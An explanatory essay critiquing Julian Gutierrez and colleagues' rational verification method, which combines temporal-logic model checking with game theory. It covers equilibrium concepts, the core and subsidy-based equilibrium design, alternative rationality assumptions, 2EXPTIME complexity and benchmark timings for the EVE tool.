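# Limits and critiques of Julian Gutierrez's rational verification approach

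## What does rational verification check, and what does it assume?

Rational verification is a method in computer science for analysing systems of several software agents that pursue different goals. An analyst supplies a model of the agents, a goal for each one and a property to check, such as that the system never crashes. The method checks whether the property holds when the agents' behaviours form an equilibrium, meaning that no agent has reason to change its own behaviour alone. It combines formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that programs behave as their designers intend, with game theory, the study of decisions among self-interested parties.

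Automated trading shows why rational verification might be useful. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices fell steeply over about half an hour and then mostly recovered. Shares in the consultancy Accenture briefly sold for a penny. In the summer-school slides *Game-Theoretic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Najib (2024) proposes treating the crash as a bug. Such a bug can come from the way programs with different owners respond to one another, even if no single program is faulty, so testing each program alone would miss it.

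Julian Gutierrez developed rational verification with Michael Wooldridge, Paul Harrenstein, Giuseppe Perelli, Muhammad Najib and others. The University of Sussex's *Foundations of Software Systems (FoSS)* page lists him as Senior Lecturer in Computer Science and AI. The work grew out of *Iterated Boolean Games*, a 2013 conference paper by Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge about players who repeatedly set variables to true or false. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) presented the general framework, and Gutierrez, Wooldridge and others published a survey in 2021.

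Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig had posed a closely related problem, "rational synthesis", in 2010. The task is to find a strategy for one program that achieves its goal, together with an equilibrium among the programs around it. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge's *Iterated Boolean Games* (2014), the journal version of the 2013 paper, uses Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig's result in its proofs.

### Correct according to whom?

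Model checking is the most successful form of formal verification. A tool takes a finite model of a program, in effect a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are possible steps, along with a formula that describes acceptable behaviour. Following the edges forever produces a run, an infinite sequence of states. The program P is correct with respect to the formula φ if every run of P satisfies φ:

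Runs(P) ⊆ Runs(φ)

If some run breaks the formula, most practical tools return that run as a counterexample.

The formula often comes from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for this purpose in 1977. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary propositional logic:

- Xφ: φ holds in the next state.
- Fφ: φ holds now or at some later point.
- Gφ: φ holds now and always.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every moment before it.

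G¬crash means that the system never crashes, and G(req → F resp) means that a response eventually follows every request. Stacking operators gives formulas such as GFp, which means that p is true infinitely often, and FGp, which means that p stays true from some moment on.

All this assumes that someone is entitled to write φ. Wooldridge and colleagues argue that a multi-agent system often has no such person. Its agents act for different owners, who give them different and possibly conflicting goals, so each agent has its own specification and there is "no single standard of correctness" for the whole system. Najib makes the same point by saying that it makes no sense to ask whether the internet is "correct".

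Wooldridge and colleagues use the auction site eBay as an example. A seller sets a deadline for bids, and many bidders respond by "sniping", which means waiting until the last possible moment to bid. A model checker could list sniping among the things bidders might do, but it would give no reason to expect sniping over anything else, because that reason lies in what the bidders want. Wooldridge and colleagues accept that one can model such a system as a bundle of programs with free choices and check it in the classical way. They object that this leaves out a lot, since some behaviour that is possible in principle "will never arise in practice" if agents choose rationally.

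The argument establishes less than its wording suggests. Someone, such as the auction house or a regulator, still has to supply the property in a rational verification query, and so still holds the system as a whole to a standard. Rational verification differs from classical verification in that it checks only the runs that arise in equilibrium, rather than every run the system could produce. Ignoring the other runs is safe only if they do not happen, which is an empirical claim about the agents. The eBay example makes it plausible that preferences help to predict behaviour, but it does not show that behaviour outside equilibrium never occurs, on eBay or elsewhere.

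### Strategies, equilibria and three questions

In an iterated Boolean game, each player i controls some true-or-false variables that no other player can set. In each of infinitely many rounds, all players choose values for their variables at the same time. Each player has a goal γᵢ, an LTL formula that the resulting run either satisfies or does not.

A strategy is a rule that tells a player what to do after each possible history. Mathematically it is a function from finite histories to choices:

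fᵢ : V* → Vᵢ

Here V* is the set of finite sequences of past rounds and Vᵢ is the set of choices open to player i. Since there are infinitely many histories, nobody can write such a function out as a table. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore represent a strategy as a finite state machine, which reads what everyone did in the last round, moves to a new internal state and outputs the next choice. Such machines cannot count without limit, so none could produce, for example, a run that alternates ever longer blocks of a's and b's. This restriction loses nothing important for LTL goals, because any LTL formula that can be satisfied is satisfied by some run that eventually repeats itself, and finite state machines can produce such runs.

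Strategies are deterministic, so one strategy per player, written σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ), fixes a single run ρ(σ). Preferences over runs are all-or-nothing. A player prefers any run that satisfies its goal to any run that does not, and is indifferent otherwise:

ρ ≽ᵢ ρ′ if and only if (ρ′ ⊨ γᵢ implies ρ ⊨ γᵢ)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". A Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy per player such that no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. With all-or-nothing goals there is a simple test for this. The combination σ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every player i, one of two things is true:

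ρ(σ) ⊨ γᵢ, or ρ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ⊭ γᵢ for every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ

The notation (σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) means that player i switches to σ′ᵢ while every other player keeps the same strategy. In words, each player either already achieves its goal or cannot achieve it by changing only its own strategy.

Write NE(M) for the set of Nash equilibria of a system M. Rational verification then asks three main questions:

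- E-Nash: does φ hold in at least one equilibrium? Formally, ∃σ ∈ NE(M) such that ρ(σ) ⊨ φ.
- A-Nash: does φ hold in every equilibrium? Formally, ∀σ ∈ NE(M), ρ(σ) ⊨ φ.
- Non-Emptiness: is there any equilibrium at all? Formally, NE(M) ≠ ∅.

Najib calls E-Nash "Nash reachability" and A-Nash "Nash invariance", after the classical questions of whether a program can reach a condition and whether it always maintains it. A formula φ fails A-Nash exactly when ¬φ passes E-Nash.

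A "yes" to A-Nash means little unless the system also passes Non-Emptiness. If a system has no equilibrium, every property passes A-Nash, even a contradictory one, because there is no equilibrium in which it could fail. Such systems are easy to build. Suppose one player sets p and wants it to match q in the opening round, while the other sets q and wants the two to differ. Whatever they choose, the loser could have won by switching, so there is no equilibrium.

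### Two robots and a handover

Suppose robot A has to pass a part to robot B. Robot A controls the variable p, "A is at the handover point", and robot B controls q, "B is at the handover point". In each round, each robot can be there or not. Both have the goal F(p ∧ q), which means that they are there together in at least one round.

If both robots go to the point and stay there, the run satisfies both goals. Neither robot can gain by changing its strategy, so meeting is an equilibrium.

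Now suppose both stay away forever, whatever the other does. Neither achieves its goal, so the second half of the test applies. If A alone changes its strategy, q is still false in every round, so p ∧ q never becomes true. The same goes for B, so staying away is also an equilibrium.

The property F(p ∧ q) therefore passes E-Nash but fails A-Nash. The robots' interests don't explain the failure, since both robots want the same thing and do worse when they stay away.

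The equilibrium assumption rules out all but one of the runs on which the handover fails. If the robots never meet on a run but A is at the point in some round t, B could behave as before until t and then turn up. A would have seen nothing unusual by then, so A would still be there and B would achieve its goal. The run therefore cannot come from an equilibrium, and the same argument applies with the robots exchanged. The only failing run left is the one on which neither robot ever shows up, which is enough for A-Nash to fail.

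Najib sets a similar exercise for EVE, a software tool for answering these questions automatically. Two agents in a file-sharing network each choose in every round between uploading and downloading. A download succeeds only if the other agent is uploading, and both want to download infinitely often. Both can succeed by taking turns. But if both try to download in every round, neither gets anything and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Najib then asks what one could change, other than the goals, so that both agents succeed in every equilibrium. For a designer, the most useful way to read a failed A-Nash check is probably that the agents' interests allow the desired outcome but the system's rules do not yet guarantee it.

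### What a verdict rests on

A "yes" or "no" from these checks applies to a real system only if the analyst knows the agents' goals and has an accurate finite model of what they can do. The agents must also use deterministic strategies, optimise perfectly and play strategies that together form an equilibrium. In their 2021 survey, Gutierrez and his co-authors acknowledge some of these conditions as limits, to varying degrees.

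An auction in the 2014 paper shows how much the results depend on the goals. The price starts at £0 and rises by £1 each round until a bidder drops out. Two bidders each want the item at or below a personal limit. In one equilibrium, the bidder with the higher limit wins. In another, the bidder with the lower limit gets the item for £0 by threatening to bid forever if the rival bids in the first round. Gutierrez and colleagues then add "bidder's pride" to the goals, a refusal to concede before reaching one's limit. With this change, unless the limits are equal, the bidder with the higher limit wins in every equilibrium and pays £1 more than the other's limit. The auction rules are the same in both versions, so an analyst who misjudges what bidders want can get the wrong verdict from a correct calculation. The survey calls for richer kinds of preference than all-or-nothing goals, such as numerical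 payoffs. These would help an analyst describe known preferences better, but would not correct a mistake about what the preferences are.

The survey acknowledges that research has concentrated on settings that are deterministic, discrete, fully observable and fully known, and that most of the real world is not like this. Small modelling choices can affect whether an equilibrium exists. Another of Najib's exercises gives students a game with no equilibrium and asks them to create one by restricting the players' actions without changing their goals. If the real agents have an option that the modeller left out, even the answer to Non-Emptiness may be wrong.

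Both the 2016 paper and the survey assume deterministic strategies "for now". This assumption rules out agents that randomise, even though randomising is sometimes sensible. In the matching game above, two players who each toss a fair coin are in equilibrium if they care about their chances of winning, so the game lacks an equilibrium partly because of the restriction. The survey does discuss systems that involve chance, and it lists uncertain environments among the open challenges.

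The definition of equilibrium assumes that agents optimise perfectly, because it compares an agent's strategy with every alternative, however hard that alternative would be to find. The survey calls this assumption the most problematic obstacle to verifying systems that include people, and it covers only software agents. It also predicts that agents which learn will need new techniques. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) takes a wider view, counting autonomous robots and human users among the usual components of multi-agent systems.

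Rational verification also assumes that the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, which does not follow from each agent being rational. Suppose robot A goes to the handover point in the first round only, and robot B in the second round only. Each strategy belongs to some equilibrium of the handover game, since either robot would succeed with a partner that kept the same timetable. But the two strategies come from different equilibria, so the robots never meet. A-Nash considers only runs produced by equilibria, and the handover example showed that if either robot turns up on such a run, the two meet. The property F(p ∨ q) → F(p ∧ q), "if either robot ever turns up, they meet", therefore passes A-Nash but is false on this run. The survey treats the choice of Nash equilibrium as open to revision and discusses alternatives such as the core, which considers deviations by groups. But its closing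 list of challenges (complexity, preferences, richer models and other solution concepts) does not include how separately owned agents would settle on the same equilibrium.

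## Is Nash equilibrium the right test of what agents will do?

Gutierrez and his co-authors raise some objections to Nash equilibrium, and other researchers have added more. Most replies replace Nash equilibrium with a different test of rational behaviour. An analyst who accepts an objection therefore has to choose a replacement, and that choice can reverse the verification result.

### Many equilibria

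In the handover game, the robots can meet or stay away forever, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, and neither E-Nash nor A-Nash predicts which will occur.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter test. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. The robots' bad equilibrium still passes this test if each robot's strategy is to stay away after every history. If they have already met, both have achieved their goals and neither can gain by changing strategy. If they have not met, neither can bring about a meeting alone, because the other will always stay away.

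The robots can only escape by moving together. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative concurrent games*, therefore turn to the core, a concept from the branch of game theory that allows binding agreements. Take a combination of strategies σ and a group of agents C. A joint strategy for C is a beneficial deviation from σ if two conditions hold:

- Under σ, no member of C achieves its goal.
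- Under the new joint strategy, every member of C achieves its goal, whatever the agents outside C do.

The core is the set of strategy combinations from which no group has a beneficial deviation. When both robots stay away from the point, both fail, but together they can deviate by going there. They can do the same on any run where they never meet, so they meet in every outcome in the core.

The condition "whatever the agents outside C do" departs from Nash equilibrium, which holds everyone else's strategy fixed. Gutierrez and colleagues argue that this would be implausible here, since agents that can cooperate can also respond to a deviation. The condition makes deviating hard, which is why the core is never empty when agents have LTL goals. Suppose that, from any starting combination of strategies, each group with a beneficial deviation makes it and keeps its new strategies. The group's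 members then achieve their goals no matter what anyone else does, so none of them will join a later deviation. Each deviation therefore secures the goals of at least one more agent, so the process stops after at most as many deviations as there are agents, at a combination of strategies in the core.

The same leniency can make the core uninformative. In the matching game, one player wants p and q to match and the other wants them to differ. One of them always wins, so the two never have a reason to deviate together. The loser cannot guarantee a win alone, because the winner might also change their choice. Every outcome is therefore in the core, and checking a property against the core is the same as checking it against every run. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the core tends to be large.

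The guarantee that the core is non-empty also depends on all-or-nothing goals. In a mean-payoff game, each agent receives a number in every state and wants the highest long-run average. Gutierrez and colleagues describe one with three players and three possible final states, in which the players receive (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). If the outcome is the first state, players 2 and 3 both gain by forcing the second instead. If it is the second, players 1 and 3 gain by forcing the third, and if it is the third, players 1 and 2 gain by forcing the first. The only alternative is to stay in the starting state, which is worse for everyone, so the core is empty.

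The core has a technical advantage over Nash equilibrium. Two models are bisimilar if each can match the other's moves step by step, so an observer could not tell them apart. If strategies depend only on the sequence of states, replacing a model with a bisimilar one can change which properties hold in a Nash equilibrium, but not which properties hold in the core.

Using the core requires a mechanism that makes agreements binding. Gutierrez and colleagues assume that one exists and leave its nature outside their work. The handover robots hardly need it, because meeting is already a Nash equilibrium and neither would break a promise to turn up. Talking beforehand might be enough. But the core can also contain outcomes that an agent would abandon if it could, as in the matching game. In those cases, a verdict is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces the agreement.

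### Changing the incentives

A designer who cannot predict which equilibrium will occur may be able to remove the bad ones. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies how an outside party, the principal, can add subsidies to a mean-payoff game. The principal chooses a whole number κᵢ(s) ≥ 0 for each agent i and state s, and agent i receives it on top of its usual payoff whenever the system is in s. These numbers must add up to at most a budget β.

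In the weak implementation version of the problem, which corresponds to E-Nash, the principal wants a scheme under which some Nash equilibrium satisfies the property φ. In strong implementation, which corresponds to A-Nash, there must be at least one Nash equilibrium and every one must satisfy φ.

*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two robots on a grid three squares wide and two high. Each robot shuttles forever between two diagonally opposite corners. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff, and reaching the next corner adds 3. The quickest route takes two moves, through either of the two middle squares, and gives an average payoff of ½ per move. If both robots use the same middle square, they can repeatedly be on it at the same time and risk colliding. This is still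 a Nash equilibrium, because neither robot can increase its average payoff by changing route.

The designer can give one robot an extra reward of 1 whenever it reaches a corner through the first middle square, which raises its average payoff on that route to 1. A similar reward leads the other robot through the second middle square, and the repeated encounters then disappear from every equilibrium. This repair is stronger than the definition requires, because each robot's payoff depends only on its own route, so the rewarded route is best whatever the other robot does.

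The same idea can repair a mean-payoff version of the handover game, in which each robot earns 1 for every round they are both at the point and nothing otherwise. Suppose a subsidy also pays a robot 1 for every round it waits there alone. A robot that is always there then averages 1, the most it can earn, whatever its partner does. So in every equilibrium both robots average 1, which requires them to be there together almost all the time. If both are there in every round, neither collects the subsidy.

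Gutierrez and colleagues note that the principal must know the whole game, including what each agent wants, and that the budget may be too small or the property impossible to achieve. They also note that a scheme may treat agents unfairly, so the 2023 paper adds constraints on the agents' total payoff or on the payoff of the worst-off agent. Another problem is that the budget counts each κᵢ(s) only once, however often the agent collects it. The grid robots collect their extra rewards forever, so the total paid to them grows without limit even though the budget is finite.

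Safety properties, such as "the robots never collide", are also difficult. A single collision has no effect on a long-run average, and the subsidies depend only on the current state, so a robot can collide once, return to its rewarded route and lose nothing. A scheme with memory could withhold all rewards after a collision. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (2024) uses reward machines, which are finite state machines that set rewards according to past events. The paper measures success by a numerical score for the whole system instead of a temporal property. One aim is to raise that score in the equilibrium that is worst for the designer, in case the agents settle on it.

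### No equilibrium at all

The matching game has no Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies, so an analyst has to check Non-Emptiness before trusting a "yes" from A-Nash. Strong implementation includes this check. The check can show that a game has no equilibrium, but the analyst still has no account of what the real system will do.

Léonard Brice, Jean-François Raskin and Marie van den Bogaard, in *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games*, found a similar weakness in a slightly different problem. They fix the strategy they want to verify for one player, called Leader, and ask whether Leader achieves its objective against every rational response by the others. The others must have no reason to change their strategies, but Leader's strategy need not be a good one. A-Nash fixes nobody's strategy and requires all the agents to be in equilibrium.

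Brice's version suits an engineer who has built one component and wants to know how it will perform among components built by others, while A-Nash suits someone assessing the whole system. The two problems are mathematically close, because one can write Leader's strategy into the rules of the game and then check every equilibrium of the resulting game.

In Brice's version of rational verification, a strategy passes automatically if it leaves the other players with no rational response. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos". Of the settings that Brice and colleagues study, it affects only subgame-perfect equilibria in mean-payoff games.

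A small game shows how this can happen. Ann and Ben take turns to stop or continue, starting with Ann. If Ann stops, both earn an average of 1. If Ben stops, both earn 2. If nobody ever stops, Ann earns 0 and Ben earns 3. A third player, Leader, has no moves and always earns 0.

Suppose that from some point on, Ann plans never to stop. Ben will then continue forever and earn 3, which leaves Ann with 0, so she would do better to stop. Now suppose that Ann plans to stop at infinitely many of her turns. Ben will stop before she does, because 2 is better than 1. But then Ann should wait for Ben to stop, which contradicts her plan. The game therefore has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the claim "Leader earns more than 1" passes, even though Leader always earns 0.

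Brice and colleagues propose testing Leader's strategy against responses that are as rational as possible. They relax the definition of equilibrium so that a player may miss out on a gain of up to ε, and they use the smallest ε for which such a response exists. In Ann and Ben's game the smallest ε is 1, and one response that qualifies is for both to stop whenever they can. Leader still earns 0, so the claim correctly fails.

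In a game with all-or-nothing goals, success can be counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the game has no exact equilibrium, the smallest workable ε is 1, and every combination of strategies qualifies because no agent can gain more than 1. The repaired A-Nash would then check every run, as classical model checking does. That seems a sensible fallback, because an analyst with no prediction about the agents has no grounds for ignoring any run.

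### Knowing what the others will do

Even when equilibria exist, agents need a way to reach one. In *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games*, Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024) object that Nash equilibrium is too strong a condition because it assumes each agent knows the others' strategies completely. Programs with different owners often cannot inspect one another to learn these strategies.

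Nakanishi and colleagues propose common knowledge of rationality instead, meaning that all the agents are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on. They model this with a set of possible worlds, each with its own combination of strategies. In each world, an agent cannot tell which of several worlds it is in. Roughly, it is rational if no other strategy would serve it better across those worlds.

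Suppose the handover can happen at either of two points, and each robot must commit to one before seeing where the other goes. In a Nash equilibrium they always choose the same point, because otherwise either could switch and succeed. "The robots meet" therefore passes A-Nash. Now suppose each robot knows its own choice but considers both choices possible for its partner. Neither point is better in both cases, so both robots are rational whatever they choose, and this can be common knowledge. They may still go to different points. The A-Nash result depends on each robot knowing where the other will go, and their shared interest in meeting does not give them that knowledge.

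Common knowledge of rationality also avoids the vacuous verdict in the matching game, because every outcome is consistent with it if each player considers both of the other's choices possible.

Nakanishi and colleagues study games in which one agent moves at a time. Their results for common knowledge cover only positional strategies, which depend on the current state and not on the history. Their bounds on the difficulty of verification are as follows.

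| Test of rationality | Strategies allowed | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge of rationality | Positional | coNEXP^NP | Σ₂ᴾ-hard |
| Common knowledge, with a limit on the number of worlds | Positional | Π₂ᴾ | coNP-hard |
| Nash equilibrium | Positional | Π₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ-hard |
| Nash equilibrium | All | PSPACE | PSPACE-hard |

Problems in coNP, Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ can be solved with polynomial memory, while coNEXP^NP allows exponentially long computations. The gap in the first row is wide, so the bounds do not show how much harder it is to check common knowledge than Nash equilibrium. The limit in the second row is polynomial in the size of the game.

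Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, require even less of agents. Their agents only avoid strongly dominated strategies. A strategy is strongly dominated if some alternative gives the agent a better result whatever the others do, so an agent can avoid such strategies without any beliefs about what the others will choose.

In one of their examples, two vehicles approach an intersection and each can move or wait. Each most wants to cross and least wants to crash, and they crash if they move at the same time. Moving immediately is not dominated, because it works well if the other vehicle waits. So both vehicles can be rational in this sense and still crash. No Nash equilibrium contains a crash, since either vehicle would have done better to wait, so "the vehicles never crash" passes A-Nash. Passing is weak assurance of safety unless each vehicle knows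 what the other will do, for example because of a traffic light.

### Threats that no one would carry out

In a Nash equilibrium, an agent's strategy can also include a threat that it would have no reason to carry out. Suppose robot B wants to pass through a corridor, and robot A wants only to avoid gridlock. B first decides whether to enter. If it does, A can give way, which satisfies both, or block the corridor, which satisfies neither. In one Nash equilibrium, B stays out because A's strategy is to block if B enters. B cannot gain by entering, and A has already achieved its goal. But if B did enter, blocking would cause the gridlock that A wants to avoid.

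Subgame perfection removes this equilibrium because it requires A's strategy to still be the best available after B enters, so A gives way. B therefore enters in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the property "B gets through" holds under subgame perfection even though it fails under Nash equilibrium. Brice and colleagues prefer subgame perfection for games played in sequence for this reason.

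The method Gutierrez and his co-authors use to find equilibria relies on threats like this. In their 2019 paper on equilibrium design, they prove that a run can come from a Nash equilibrium if no agent could secure more by deviating when all the others then act to minimize its payoff. Everyone follows the run until somebody deviates, and then the rest punish the deviator, even if this leaves them worse off. Since nobody deviates in equilibrium, the punishment is never carried out. Some of the runs that pass this test may therefore depend on punishments that no agent would choose to inflict.

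Subgame perfection does less to remove such threats when goals are all-or-nothing. In the auction from the previous section, the bidder with the lower limit could get the item for £0 by threatening to bid forever. Suppose that, after every history, this bidder keeps bidding and the rival drops out. Once the price passes the lower limit, the bidder making the threat fails whether or not it keeps bidding, so it has no reason to stop. The rival cannot win against someone who never drops out. The threat therefore survives subgame perfection, although a real bidder would care about overpaying. A stricter equilibrium concept will not correct this, because the fault is in the description of what bidders want.

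The core has its own problem with threats, because a deviating group must succeed against every response, including those that hurt the agents making them. To deal with this, Gutierrez and colleagues define a "strong core", in which a deviation must succeed if the others carry on as before, but otherwise only has to succeed against responses that leave every original winner still winning.

They illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose a or b once. Player 1 wins if both choose a. Player 2 wins if player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b. If player 1 chooses b, nobody wins. The outcome in which both choose a is in the core, because if player 2 switched to b, player 1 could respond by also choosing b, so that nobody wins. It is not in the strong core, because player 1 would no longer be winning after that response. The strong core may be wrong to exclude this outcome on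 those grounds, since player 1 loses once player 2 switches, whether or not player 1 retaliates.

The strong core can also be empty. It always contains an outcome in games with two or three players, but Gutierrez and colleagues used an automated search to find a four-player game in which it contains none. They describe the example as counter-intuitive and hard to find by hand. Checking that a property holds in every outcome in the strong core therefore needs the same precaution as A-Nash, because every property passes when there are no outcomes to check.

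## Can it be computed for systems of useful size?

When agents have LTL goals, E-Nash, A-Nash and Non-Emptiness are all 2EXPTIME-complete. Roughly, any algorithm needs on the order of 2^(2^n) steps for the hardest inputs of size n, which is about 4.3 billion steps for n = 5 and about 1.8 × 10^308 for n = 10. Ordinary LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory, and known algorithms take singly exponential time. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, call this complexity a key barrier to wider use.

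These figures describe worst cases, and typical inputs may be far easier. The number of states also matters less than the length of the goals. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential only in the length of the goals. A system with many states might therefore be manageable if it has few agents with short goals. But k true-or-false variables can produce 2^k states, so the number of states can itself be a problem.

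### Where the difficulty comes from

The hardness comes from LTL synthesis, the older problem of deciding whether some program can make a given formula φ true whatever its environment does. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, and any synthesis question can be turned into an E-Nash question.

Take a game with two players. Player 1 stands for the program and has the goal φ, while player 2 stands for the surroundings and has the goal ¬φ. Some Nash equilibrium of this game satisfies φ exactly when player 1 can force φ:

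- Suppose an equilibrium satisfies φ. Player 2 fails in it and, by the definition of equilibrium, cannot succeed by changing strategy. So player 1's strategy makes φ true whatever player 2 does.
- Suppose player 1 has a strategy that forces φ. Pair it with any strategy for player 2. Player 1 succeeds and player 2 cannot do better, so the pair is an equilibrium that satisfies φ.

An algorithm for E-Nash would therefore also solve synthesis, so E-Nash is at least as hard as synthesis. The same game shows that A-Nash is too, because ¬φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when player 1 cannot force φ. The answer to A-Nash is therefore the opposite of the answer to synthesis.

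For Non-Emptiness, Gutierrez and his co-authors use the matching game. To find out whether a game has an equilibrium that satisfies φ, they add two agents who play the matching game against each other but are both satisfied whenever φ holds. If φ fails, one of them loses and would do better by switching, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that satisfies φ.

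This argument works with just two agents with opposite goals, so the difficulty does not depend on having many agents. It comes from determining what an agent can force when its goal may be any LTL formula. A better algorithm cannot remove this worst case, so progress has to come from restricting the inputs or finding that the inputs people care about are easier.

### How EVE works

The 2020 paper describes EVE's algorithm, which first translates each agent's goal into an automaton that reads a run state by state. Every state of the automaton has a whole number called a priority, and the run satisfies the goal exactly when the smallest priority that recurs forever is even. For GFp, the automaton needs only two states, one with priority 0 that it visits whenever p is true and one with priority 1 that it visits whenever p is false. The number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the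 length of the formula.

EVE then combines the automata with the system into one large graph, whose nodes record both the state of the system and the progress of every goal. On this graph it answers E-Nash as follows:

1. Choose a set of agents to be the winners. The rest are losers.
2. For each loser, find the nodes from which all the other agents together can stop it from achieving its goal. This means solving a parity game, a two-player game in which one side wants the smallest recurring priority to be even and the other wants it to be odd.
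3. Delete every node where the others cannot stop some loser. Also delete every joint move that would let a loser escape to such a node by changing only its own action.
4. Search the remaining graph for a run that satisfies every winner's goal and the property φ. If there is one, the answer is "yes". If not, try another set of winners, and answer "no" once every set has failed.

As in the previous section, threats of punishment keep the losers from leaving the run found in step 4. To answer A-Nash, EVE searches for an equilibrium that satisfies ¬φ and answers "yes" if there is none.

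In the handover game, the A-Nash question for F(p ∧ q) becomes a search for an equilibrium in which the robots never meet, so both are losers. Each can stop the other from winning by staying away, so every node where they have not yet met is kept. But if either robot is at the point, the other could join it there, so step 3 deletes all joint moves that put a robot at the point. The only joint move left is for both to stay away, and the search returns the run on which neither robot ever goes to the point.

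With n agents there are 2^n possible sets of winners, but EVE has to solve only one parity game per agent because it can store the results and reuse them for each set.

### How far EVE gets

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, on an ordinary desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria for simpler kinds of goal. MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, uses a logic that can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium, but it handles only strategies without memory.

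One test used a gossip protocol, in which several servers hold copies of the same data. Each server alternates between serving clients and exchanging updates, and its goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. The table gives times in seconds, with a limit of two hours.

| Servers | States | Edges | EVE: Non-Emptiness | EVE: E-Nash | EVE: A-Nash | PRALINE: Non-Emptiness | MCMAS: Non-Emptiness |
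|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 3.51 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 760.65 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.30 | 35.80 | 25.77 | 10.06 | over 7,200 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 16.63 | 633.68 | 336.42 | 255.02 | over 7,200 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203.05 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | 5,156.48 | over 7,200 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697.49 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

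EVE is the fastest of the three tools from four servers upwards. The table omits the other two tools' times for E-Nash and A-Nash because neither supports those questions directly. Gutierrez and colleagues had to add the two matching-game agents, which made the game those tools had to solve larger.

The rapid growth in EVE's running time outweighs the encouraging comparison. Going from five servers to six multiplies its time for Non-Emptiness by about 7, adding a seventh multiplies it by 12, and adding an eighth multiplies it by 23. The largest system has only 256 states. The servers' goals are very short, so long formulas cannot explain the slowdown.

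A second test used a protocol in which processes vote on who may access a shared data item. With eight processes, the game has only nine states but 1,280 edges. EVE solved each of the three problems in under 13 minutes. For Non-Emptiness, the largest case PRALINE solved had seven processes and took 36 minutes, while the largest MCMAS solved had five and took 29 minutes.

In a third test, two robots had to reach opposite corners of grids of 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 cells with obstacles. Gutierrez and colleagues checked whether some equilibrium avoids collisions. The running time jumped whenever the robots' coordinates needed another binary digit, because the formula for "no collision" compares the two positions digit by digit and each extra digit enlarged its automaton. Translating even a common safety requirement into an automaton can therefore be slow.

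Gutierrez and colleagues chose their examples to measure performance, not for their importance to AI. The tests show that the method works on small protocols but give little reason to expect it to handle something like an automated market. The University of Oxford's *Publications* page for EVE lists nothing after the 2020 paper, so these may be the developers' latest timings. Other tools solve somewhat different problems. EAGLE checks whether given strategies form an equilibrium, UPPAAL estimates approximate equilibria statistically, and PRISM-games analyses systems that involve chance.

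Gutierrez has also worked on solving parity games faster. The University of Sussex lists a 2023 paper on a matrix-based approach and a May 2026 paper, with Hernandez, Garcia and Tack, on "no-opponent-cycle propagators". In constraint programming, a propagator is a procedure that rules out choices that cannot be part of a solution. The fastest established algorithms for parity games take quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) proposes a polynomial-time algorithm. If other researchers confirm it, it would settle a question that has been open for more than 30 years.

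Faster parity game solvers would speed up EVE only to a limited extent. In the 2020 experiments, the bottleneck was building the parity game from the goals and the system description, not solving it. Even a polynomial-time solver would have to work on a graph that can be doubly exponential in the length of the goals, so rational verification would remain 2EXPTIME-complete.

### Simpler goals

Gutierrez and his co-authors reply to the complexity objection mainly by restricting agents' goals. EVE's algorithm shows why this helps. If it is easy to work out when the other agents can punish one agent, most of the remaining work is an ordinary search for a run.

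Safety goals are a simple example. Suppose every goal has the form Gψ, where ψ describes a single state, such as "there is no gridlock". To find the states from which the others can defeat an agent, one works backwards from the states where ψ is false. This takes polynomial time if the model lists every state explicitly. Only an LTL search remains, so E-Nash becomes PSPACE-complete, the same as LTL model checking. However, no agent's goal can require that something eventually happens, which rules out the handover robots' goal, F(p ∧ q).

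General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), covers goals about things that keep happening. Its formulas have this form:

(GFψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GFψₘ) → (GFφ₁ ∧ … ∧ GFφₙ)

Each ψ and φ again describes a single state. The formula means that if all the conditions on the left recur forever, so do all those on the right. For example, GFq → GF(p ∧ q) expresses the goal "if robot B keeps coming to the handover point, the robots keep meeting there".

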